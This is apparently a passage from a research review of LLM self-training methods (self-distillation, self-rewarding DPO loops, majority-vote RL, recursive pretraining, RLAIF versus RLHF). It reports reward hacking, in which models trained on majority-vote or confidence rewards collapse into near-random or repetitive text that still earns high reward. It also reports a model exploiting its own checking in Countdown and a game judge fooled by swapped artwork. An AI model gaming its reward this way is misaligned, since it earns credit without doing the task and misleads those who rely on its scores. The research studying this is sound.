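The method also takes little compute. It needs one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needs eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. GRPO also gets no training signal from a problem when all eight attempts earn the same reward, while self-distillation still has a target at every token. But Zhao and colleagues warn that accuracy can collapse after more than 100 training steps.

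### Loss of expressed uncertainty

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) reported large drops in math scores after training with SDPO, a closely related method. After training on about 14,000 math problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 41% lower on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B with thinking on dropped 12%, and Qwen3-1.7B dropped 46%, more than the "up to 40%" in the abstract. These appear to be relative drops. Training with GRPO on the same problems raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

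Kim and colleagues trace the losses to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step. They varied two things, the first being how much the extra context reveals. They had the DeepSeek model answer 100 problems that it usually got wrong, with four levels of help, and counted how often it used ten such words.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
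|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The words did not disappear only because the answers were shorter. Their rate fell from 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

A model that can see the solution has little need to recheck its work, but the student will not have the solution. To test whether this matters, the researchers ran SFT on 800 correct answers that the model had written without help and, separately, on 800 that it had written with the full solution in view. The first set lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, and the second lowered it to 20.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that gains grew with the share of correct programs in the training set, but here the score fell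 sharply even though every training answer was correct.

The two sets also differed in length, so this test alone cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues therefore penalized the ten words during GRPO, without a teacher. Answers became shorter and less accurate, although the decline was smaller than under SDPO. This is causal evidence that suppressing the words reduces accuracy, but it can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from that of the checking that follows, because "check" and "alternatively" are among the ten words and often begin a new line of reasoning.

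The self-distilled model failed an AIME problem that asks how many ways a 2×3 grid can be filled with digits under two conditions. It worked out that each column must sum to 9 and the top row to 8, but didn't use the second fact when counting and answered 1,000. The GRPO-trained model rechecked its constraints and found the right answer, 45.

The other variable was task coverage, the range of problems in training. The experiments trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on the training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On unseen contest problems, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and it still scored below the starting model after training on the full dataset.

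This may explain why earlier reports on SDPO were favorable, since a short, confident method can be enough for familiar tasks. SDPO's chemistry benchmark has only six main types of question, and its programming experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems.

Kim and colleagues also reran Zhao and colleagues' setup on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose early and then fell when thinking mode was on for the teacher only, but fell throughout when it was on for both teacher and student. The early gain therefore seems to depend on the teacher using thinking mode while the student does not.

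### Loss of variety

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, June 2026) describes another drawback. A problem can have several correct solutions, but the teacher sees one demonstration at a time and favors attempts that resemble it. If the demonstrations come from the student's own correct attempts, its most common correct solution will also be the most common demonstration.

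For a frozen teacher and demonstrations $d$, Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the distribution that training aims for:

$$P^*(y)\propto P(y)\,e^{\,b(y)/(1+\beta)},\qquad b(y)=\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{P_d(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

Here $P(y)$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $P_d(y)$ is that probability once the model has seen demonstration $d$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The boost $b(y)$ is the average increase in the answer's log probability from seeing a demonstration. Reinforcement learning uses the reward in place of $b(y)$. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps their probabilities in the same proportions as in the starting model.

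Suppose a model uses correct method A 60% of the time and correct method B 20% of the time, so three quarters of its correct demonstrations use A. A demonstration of A changes the probabilities of A and B to 90% and 5%, and a demonstration of B changes them to 30% and 60%. With $\beta=0$, the ratio of A to B rises from 3 to about 7. It would stay at 3 if there were equal numbers of A and B demonstrations.

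The researchers tested this on a path-finding task with Qwen3-1.7B. The model read a graph and wrote a route from the start to one of two targets, passing through a chain of birds, fruit or some other category. Several routes were correct, some shorter than others. Self-distillation did well on ordinary graphs, but its answers used fewer categories than GRPO's. It failed completely on harder graphs, which blocked some routes to one of the targets. Varied demonstrations from another trained model did not restore variety, so unbalanced demonstrations can't be the whole cause.

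They also trained two models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

| Model and method | One attempt (pass@1) | 16 attempts (pass@16) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better with one attempt but worse with 16. The pass@16 scores exaggerate the difference in useful variety because varied guesses at a multiple-choice question are sometimes right by luck. The path-finding results are stronger evidence because a random route is unlikely to be correct.

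### Does the solution do the teaching?

Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt gives the teacher the answer but also changes how it writes. Two papers from August 2026 try to separate these effects. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) kept the student's problem the same but showed the teacher a solution to a different problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the student's problem. The table gives average accuracy on the three contests that Zhao and colleagues used.

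| Extra material in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% | 18.7% |
| None | 41.0% | 0.8% |
| The final answer only | 39.4% | 15.3% |
| The solution to the same problem | 40.5% | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other math problems | 41.2% | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | Not tested | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error added | Not tested | 29.6% |
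| The solution to 1 + 1 | Not tested | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | Not tested | 15.9% |

The 1.7B runs followed Zhao and colleagues' setup, in which only the teacher had thinking turned on. A teacher with no extra material worked as well as one with the solution, so the difference in thinking mode can account for the whole gain. When Ichihara and colleagues turned thinking on for both the teacher and the student, the model's AIME 2024 score fell slightly, from 49.9% to 49.2%, even though the teacher had the solution.

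In the 4B runs, thinking was turned off for both copies of the model and in the tests. The teacher in these runs needed a substantial piece of worked mathematics, but it did not have to concern the same problem or even be correct. These runs also did not reduce variety relative to the starting model. When the teacher was given the solution to the same problem, the chance of at least one correct answer in 12 attempts rose from 40% to 48%.

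In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) ran a similar comparison at three model sizes, always with the student's thinking turned off. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks after training on math problems.

| Teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.3% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Thinking on, no solution | 32.0% | 48.5% | 60.3% |
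| Thinking on, correct solution | 36.1% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 24.4% | 37.3% | 59.5% |
| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 34.3% | 44.5% | 67.6% |

With a thinking teacher, the correct solution added nine points at 4B and four at 1.7B, but nothing at 8B. When Shrestha and Tessier trained on science problems instead, it gave no consistent benefit at any size. With a non-thinking teacher, a solution to the wrong problem did better than the correct one at all three sizes in mathematics.

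That last result may be partly an artifact of the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagreed most about stylistic words, so they capped how much any one token could add to the loss. In the derivative example, "6x" adds 0.61. With a cap below that, raising the probability of "6x" no longer reduces the loss, but raising that of "3x" still does. The push on "6x", the teacher's choice, changes from +0.45 to −0.025, so training makes it less likely.

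For non-thinking teachers, both August papers set the cap at one millionth or less, which would reverse the push on almost every token that the teacher favors more than the student does. If their code follows the published formula, the correct solution could give worse results simply because it makes the teacher and student disagree more. The reversal could also explain why the 4B model fell to 0.8% when the teacher had no extra material, since an uncapped loss would pull the student back toward its starting point. Shrestha and Tessier's measurements are inconclusive, because in mathematics the student's predictions moved against the solution's influence at 1.7B and 8B but with it at 4B. A run without the cap would test this explanation directly.

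The results with a thinking teacher are more reliable on this point because the cap there was 0.05 or 0.06 and affected fewer tokens. However, both papers trained each version only once, and Ichihara and colleagues found that padding prompts differently changed the 4B averages by three to five points.

### Strong starting models and the choice of context

The largest gains came from models that were not using abilities they already had. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 19% on the three contests before training and about 50% after learning from a thinking teacher, a gain of about 31 points. Shrestha and Tessier then turned thinking on, which let the original model use its full reasoning. It scored 62.5% and the trained models scored about 64.4%, a gain of about two points, whether or not training included the solution.

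Gains also depended on how often the model could already solve a problem. Ichihara and colleagues sorted 90 contest problems by how often Qwen3-1.7B had solved them in 48 attempts. Self-distillation with the correct solutions added about five successes per problem on those the model had solved 13 to 24 times. It added only three successes in total on the 22 problems the model had never solved, and the model lost half a success per problem on the ten it had always solved. The 4B model with thinking off did somewhat better on problems it had never solved, gaining about one success per problem.

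These results fit the claim that a good model gains little from teaching itself, and Kim and colleagues found that it can also get worse. But these studies trained models with up to about eight billion parameters, and none compared self-distillation with training on human preference labels.

Context that reveals more of the solution doesn't always work better. Shrestha and Tessier compared five kinds of context on AIME 2024, using Qwen3-8B with a non-thinking teacher. The model scored 61.1% with the dataset's own solutions, 66.7% with final answers alone, and 31.1% with short hints about the method. It scored highest, at 69.4%, with reasoning that Qwen3-8B itself had written after seeing the dataset's solution, compared with 63.3% for reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B. The model may learn more easily from reasoning in its own style, although these runs used the tiny cap.

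Nicolicioiu and colleagues expect error messages to make the teacher's guidance more relevant because the messages concern the student's own attempt, but they did not test this.

The extra context can also be an instruction. In a method that Kim and colleagues cite, the teacher receives an instruction to be concise and the student trains without it. This shortened answers to competition math problems by more than half. A company that wants plain paragraphs could do the same with a one-sentence instruction. For the landlord question, someone could tell the teacher that deposit rules vary by place, and training could then make the student more likely to ask where the user lives. Neither case would require preference labels, but a person would have to notice the problem and describe it.

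## Experiments with repeated rounds of self-training

If one round of self-training improves a model's answers and its judgement, the next round starts with a better model, and the gains could add up. The gains could also shrink as the model runs out of answers it can improve, or errors could build up until accuracy falls. Experiments have produced all three outcomes. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the standard for a good answer changes along with the model.

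### A model that judges its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B both write answers and judge them. Each round had four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
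4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO.

The model depended heavily on human data before the first round of self-training. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model wrote the judgements, but the researchers kept only those that matched human rankings. Llama 2-Chat had itself been trained on more than a million human annotations. To decide when to stop each run, the researchers used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare checkpoints.

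Yuan and colleagues count the training on human data as the first of three iterations, so only two rounds used the model's own judgements.

| | After human seed data | After self-judged round 1 | After self-judged round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the first column | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
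| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second round added about as much to the win rate as the first. But GPT-4 picked the winners, and the answers had more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the win rate. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the later models by growing margins. That comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length, since people can favour long answers too.

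The model also became a slightly better judge, though most of the improvement came from human rankings. Training on examples of judging drawn from those rankings had raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds together added 3.0 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, and they did not run a third self-judged round.

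### Why the gains stop after a few rounds

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a third round. Their method, DICE, needs no judging prompt because it scores answers by DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the rise in an answer's log probability. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. Each later round scored answers by the change in their log probability during the round before it.

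Both starting models had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The table gives their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, statistically corrected for answer length. The "prompted judge" rows show a method closer to that of Yuan and colleagues.

| Model and source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
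| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

Every score fell in the third round, and one model ended below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

Much of the first-round gain also depended on a human-designed correction. The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers, and preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward, set so that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. After one round of training only on its own pairs, Zephyr had a win rate of 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it.

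Chen and colleagues also tried mixing pairs from the original dataset back in. The best mixture for Zephyr was half original pairs, which added 1.8 points to its win rate. For Llama it was a tenth, which added 0.6 points. Training only on the original pairs did much worse. After two more rounds on them, Zephyr's win rate dropped to 5.0%, while Llama's rose to 21.0%. This partly supports the claim that labels must be fresh, because labels on old answers had lost value for one of the models. But the model itself produced the fresh labels that worked better.

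Song and colleagues studied why repeated training on self-judged outputs stops helping. They had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters filter their own answers to grade-school math problems, then retrained the models on the answers that remained, and repeated the process. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size, so further filtering could add little. When the 7B model filtered by the probability of the word "Correct" instead of a written judgement, its gap closed after one round.

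The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, because part of the gain came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from getting better at math.

The 7B model's answers also became less varied over the rounds. It became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to identify rare correct answers, so on some questions it converges on a wrong one.

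### Majority-vote training and the same answer to everything

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle hundreds of times, with a new reward calculation at every step. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for each one that matched the most common final answer to that problem. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the true answers.

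On two of the three training sets, training on majority-vote answers led to about the same peak accuracy on unseen contest problems as training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 competition problems, the two methods performed similarly at first. Accuracy with majority-vote training then peaked after 400 to 600 steps and fell, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. Repeated problems cannot have caused the decline, because it began during the first pass through DAPO, which takes nearly 1,100 steps.

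The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward was based on matching the majority answer, so samples that all gave the same answer earned a perfect reward. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

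- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted on every problem once, and its votes served as the answers for the whole run. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method. The fixed votes included the model's mistakes, but they differed from problem to problem, so repeating one answer no longer paid.
- **Easier problems.** The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the model's samples agreed most. Accuracy held up through three passes and came close to that of training on the full set with true answers.
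- **Early stopping.** The researchers held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked.

The first two remedies use no outside judgement of the model's answers. The third uses a small number of correct answers, but only to monitor the training.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On DAPO, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Some settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

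They conclude that collapse always happens eventually, but one of their own runs is an exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a much stronger model's reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout training. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

A comparison of seven models supports the same conclusion. Models that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses to choose which model to train. They say this test takes little compute and needs no true answers. But they define collapse as the point when fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires the true answers.

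### Different self-rewards fail in different ways

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four measures of confidence as ways to turn a model's output into a reward, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Two of these measures involve entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Self-reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common final answer | Slow decline |
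| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | High token probabilities, multiplied together | Answers became too short |
| Average log probability per token | High token probabilities, averaged over the answer | Repetitive text |
| Low entropy per token | Few plausible next tokens, averaged over the answer | Repetitive text |

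Rewarding the probability of the whole answer again favoured short answers. Averaging the log probabilities also failed, although He et al. suggest it would probably fix this bias. That average is the reward in the fourth row, which they list as "trajectory-level entropy". Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so padding an answer with them raises the average.

The researchers also trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 math problems, using the same average log probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the correctness of the model's greedy answer had changed on only three problems, with two going from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. This is what we would expect from sharpening, and it suggests that the early gains in accuracy come mostly from making the model choose its right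 answers more reliably.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping training at 600 steps. Majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. Their convergence theorem cannot explain this, because it predicts that the model will settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, not on the same answer to every problem.

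In October 2026, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed that the problems drag each other along because they share parameters. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. Let the model's leaning toward plus on problem $i$ be

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a habit that affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strong that effect is. The probability of answering plus is $p=\sigma(z_i)$. With three samples per vote, training moves the leaning on average by an amount proportional to $F(z_i)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, toward whichever answer is already more likely. Over the whole set of problems,

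$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\bar F,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar F$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems.

The first term is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as $N$ grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term is the change in the shared habit, which every problem contributes to, and it does not slow down.

If half the problems lean toward each answer, their contributions cancel and $\bar F$ is zero. Random sampling will still tilt the shared habit slightly toward one answer. This tilt grows while the problems are undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once they are outside that range. The outcome depends on whether sharpening moves the problems out of the undecided range before the tilt can flip them all to one answer. Adding problems slows the sharpening, which gives the tilt more time to grow.

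Ding estimates the number of problems at which the tilt starts to win as

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F_{\max}/F(a)\big]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the first random tilt, $a$ is the strength of the initial leanings and $F_{\max}$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and a 62% initial preference on each problem, the threshold was about 540 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, while the majority-vote reward approached its maximum. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the threshold to about a quarter.

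This account fits the finding that training on DAPO's easier problems delayed collapse, since a model is already outside the undecided range on a problem when a large majority of its answers agree. But that subset was also smaller, which would delay collapse for the same reason.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, which had to compare the sums of two groups of digits. One version was designed so that no parameter change could shift all the answers in the same direction. It never collapsed until Ding added a shared shift back in. That is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, but the theory's best predictions of which runs would collapse were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

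Accuracy still fell to chance when the network was rewarded for keeping the two answers balanced overall. It stopped giving the same answer to every input but followed another arbitrary rule instead.

### Gains that build up under an outside check

Self-training keeps working for more rounds when something outside the model checks which answers are right. In the July 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, a 14B model learned to write complete video games from short descriptions. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 111 reference projects. In each later round, the model wrote eight attempts at every training description, and a game engine tried to launch them. The researchers added the projects that launched without errors to the reference projects, then retrained from the original model on the combined set.

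The table shows results on 25 descriptions of kinds of games that the model had not trained on. The last row is the third row divided by the first.

| | After reference projects | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that launch cleanly | 8.8% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| Descriptions with a clean launch in 32 attempts | 84% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Attempts that launch and follow the description | 5.0% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 14.4% |
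| Share of launching games that follow the description | 57% | 54% | 40% | 34% |

The launch rate rose in every round, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results. An 8B model also improved in each of three rounds, from 3.5% to 17.0% overall. Unlike in the self-judged loops, variety did not shrink by these measures. The number of training descriptions with at least one working game grew from 48 to 77 to 101.

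Two controls help explain the gains. Adding 67 extra copies of reference projects lowered the launch rate to 5.6%, so the improvement did not come from training on the references more often. When the researchers repeated the first round with 67 working games from a later version of the model, the launch rate reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%, so later rounds supplied better examples as well as more of them.

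In competitive programming, where the check was a set of tests, a second round also helped, adding about 2.6 points after the first added about 5.3. Neither experiment went beyond three rounds, so they show that gains can build up over a few rounds but don't show that they continue indefinitely.

### Why an outside check stays reliable, and what it misses

A majority vote changes whenever the model does, so if training makes a mistake more common, the vote becomes more likely to reward it. By contrast, a compiler, test suite or proof checker applies the same rules to every version of a model. He and colleagues point out that such a check is often far easier than the task. For example, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A mathematician may need weeks to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify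 in seconds.

Even a reliable check gives no training signal on problems that the model always or never solves, so a developer has to keep finding new problems that the model solves only some of the time.

A check also tests only what someone has built into it. The game engine checked only whether a project launched. As the last row of the table shows, the number of games that launched and followed the description nearly tripled, but by the third round about two thirds of the games that launched did not follow it. Zhou and colleagues also required at least three files per project. Without some such rule, a nearly empty project could pass.

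Proof checkers such as Lean have the same limit, since they can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. This matters when software translates the problems into formal language, as it did for the millions of problems that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on. No engine or proof checker can determine whether a reply about a rental deposit should have asked where the user lives.

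A judge with broader standards can assess more but may be easier to fool. The game benchmark's official judge is a GPT-5.5 model that evaluates the running game. Replacing plain coloured shapes with randomly chosen artwork raised the game's art score by 80%, with no change to its code.

A strict check that rejects correct programs can also harm training, depending on the method. A filter can discard many correct programs with little harm, but in reinforcement learning, rejecting a correct program makes the model less likely to produce it again. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO with a checker that rejected a quarter of the correct programs. According to an accurate checker, 61% of the model's training attempts were correct, compared with 70% in a run without the false rejections.

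He and colleagues studied a case between self-judgement and an outside check. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. The model checked its own solutions by following a written prompt. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. The model did much better with this method than when it was rewarded for average log probability.

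He et al. group this experiment with those that use external checks, but the model did the checking, so the reliability of the checks depended on its abilities. A short program could have checked the sums without error. The pretrained 1.7B model improved with only one of two checking prompts. The post-trained version improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

### Recursive training on generated text

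The strongest warnings about self-training concern a different procedure, in which a model continues pretraining on ordinary text it wrote itself. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, note that reports of collapse usually come from very small models, so they tested this procedure on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and trained on them.

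Performance declined gradually. When the models wrote without a prompt, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9% to 58.6%, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3% to 63.6%. Starting each text with a few words from the original training data did not prevent the decline. Three filters were tested, which kept only texts to which the model gave high, middling or low probability, but none raised the 7B model's average above its starting point. In a control experiment, training on a billion tokens from a curated collection of existing text instead raised the 7B model's average to 60.6% and left the 13B model's at 65.3%.

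The usual reply is that developers don't have to train on generated text alone. Shafayat and colleagues list mixing data and reliable verification among the remedies that other researchers have proposed. Nakamura and colleagues tested neither. They trained their models only on generated text, and their filter used only the model's own probabilities.

The video game experiment offers some evidence on both, although it involved fine-tuning on complete projects. In their run with a lenient check, Zhou and colleagues also kept all 111 reference projects in the training set, and the launch rate barely changed. Keeping the reference data may have prevented a decline, but the model improved only when the check also rejected broken games.

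## Experiments that compare human and model-made preference labels

A program can check whether a game launches, but only a person or another model can judge whether a reply is helpful. Those who argue for human labels expect people to be the better judges, at least once a model is good. To test this directly, researchers can keep the prompts, answers and training method fixed and change only whether people or a model label the answers.

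### Human and AI feedback on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and model-made preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. They took public datasets in which people had already compared pairs of answers, and had the company's PaLM 2 Large model label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, and used each to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, with reinforcement learning.

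The researchers gave PaLM 2 Large both answers, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". An answer's position can affect a model's preference, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results.

People then ranked the trained models' outputs. The table shows how often they preferred each trained model's outputs to those of the SFT model, the model before reinforcement learning. The last two rows come from follow-up experiments with a smaller labeler.

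| Who judged the answers during training | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 71% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, through a reward model | 68% | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, scoring answers directly | 74% | 66% |

In direct comparisons, human raters preferred the model trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Because the raters were human, any bias would probably favor the model trained on human labels, which makes the tie more convincing.

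On the third task, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. AI feedback clearly did better, but the measure is narrow, since a model that refused every request would score 100%.

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% of the time that people agreed with each other on the same dataset. The comparison favors the model because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeler had been very confident. On harmlessness, it agreed with people on just 72% of pairs, but training on its labels produced a model that people rated harmless more often than the one trained on human labels. Some of those disagreements probably came from mistakes in the human labels, which would fit Lambert's description of human labels as noisy.

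The experiment leaves part of the argument untested because the human labels came from datasets older than PaLM 2, in which people had compared answers written by other models. The model being trained was also small and had plenty of room to improve. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

### When the labeler is no larger than the model

Because PaLM 2 Large could pass on judgement that the smaller model lacked, the main experiment shows that a larger model can replace people as the source of preference labels, but not that a model can improve itself. Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments in which the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

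In the first experiment, PaLM 2 Extra-Small labeled the summary pairs. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the larger labeler was used, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first experiment was not quite self-improvement, because the labeler had been trained to follow general instructions, while the model being trained had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

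The small labeler agreed with confident human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, 15 points below the large one, yet the win rate was only three points lower. This may be because the reward model learns from thousands of labels, so many random errors cancel out.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with direct ratings from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. These scores served as the reward. For helpful replies, the rater was the same checkpoint that training started from. People preferred the trained model to that checkpoint 66% of the time. This is self-improvement in the strict sense because it used no larger model and no new human labels, although people still supplied the prompts and the rating instructions. The rater did not change during training, just as the labels stayed fixed in the stable version of majority-vote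 training.

The 66% is slightly above the 64% for human feedback, but the two methods differ in more than the labeler. Direct scoring rates the model's current answers, whereas a reward model learns from old pairs and can become unreliable as the model changes. When the same small labeler was used to score summaries directly and to label pairs for a reward model, raters preferred the model trained by direct scoring 60% of the time. A fair comparison would also have people label the current model's answers.

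Even so, the result contradicts the claim that a model cannot detect flaws in its own answers, at least for a small model.

### Judges and label formats in newer experiments

Newer studies often use language models to judge which model is better, and these judges could favor a model that learned from similar ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checks for this on a small scale by using both people and four language models to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

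| Majority verdict | Trained model wins | Tie | Trained model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The language models and people agreed on which model was better. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the comparisons according to the language models and 85% according to people. With ties included, the language models rated the trained model almost 13 points higher than people did, mainly because people called many more ties. The human raters were not experts, and the test was small.

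The form of the human label can also matter. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several kinds of human feedback. In one version, people ranked two of the model's answers, as in ordinary preference labeling. In another, each pair was an answer and a revision that addressed a single highlighted passage. The second kind of pair produced a better model. Pairing the original answer with the last in a series of revisions also gave a large improvement.

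Both people and a GPT-4 judge evaluated the models. Every version except the one with ranked answers had an extra round of supervised fine-tuning, which could account for part of the difference. The result still makes sense, because a revision, unlike a ranking, shows the model what to write instead. For the landlord question, a labeler could highlight the thirty-day deadline, and the revision could replace it with a question about where the user lives.

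### Sending the right pairs to people

When people check a random sample of a good model's answers or preference labels, they find few errors. If the model's labels match people's on 95% of pairs, having people relabel 1,000 random pairs changes only about 50 labels. Relabeling only the pairs the model is likely to get wrong avoids wasting effort on correct labels, but it requires a way to find those pairs without paying people to label everything.

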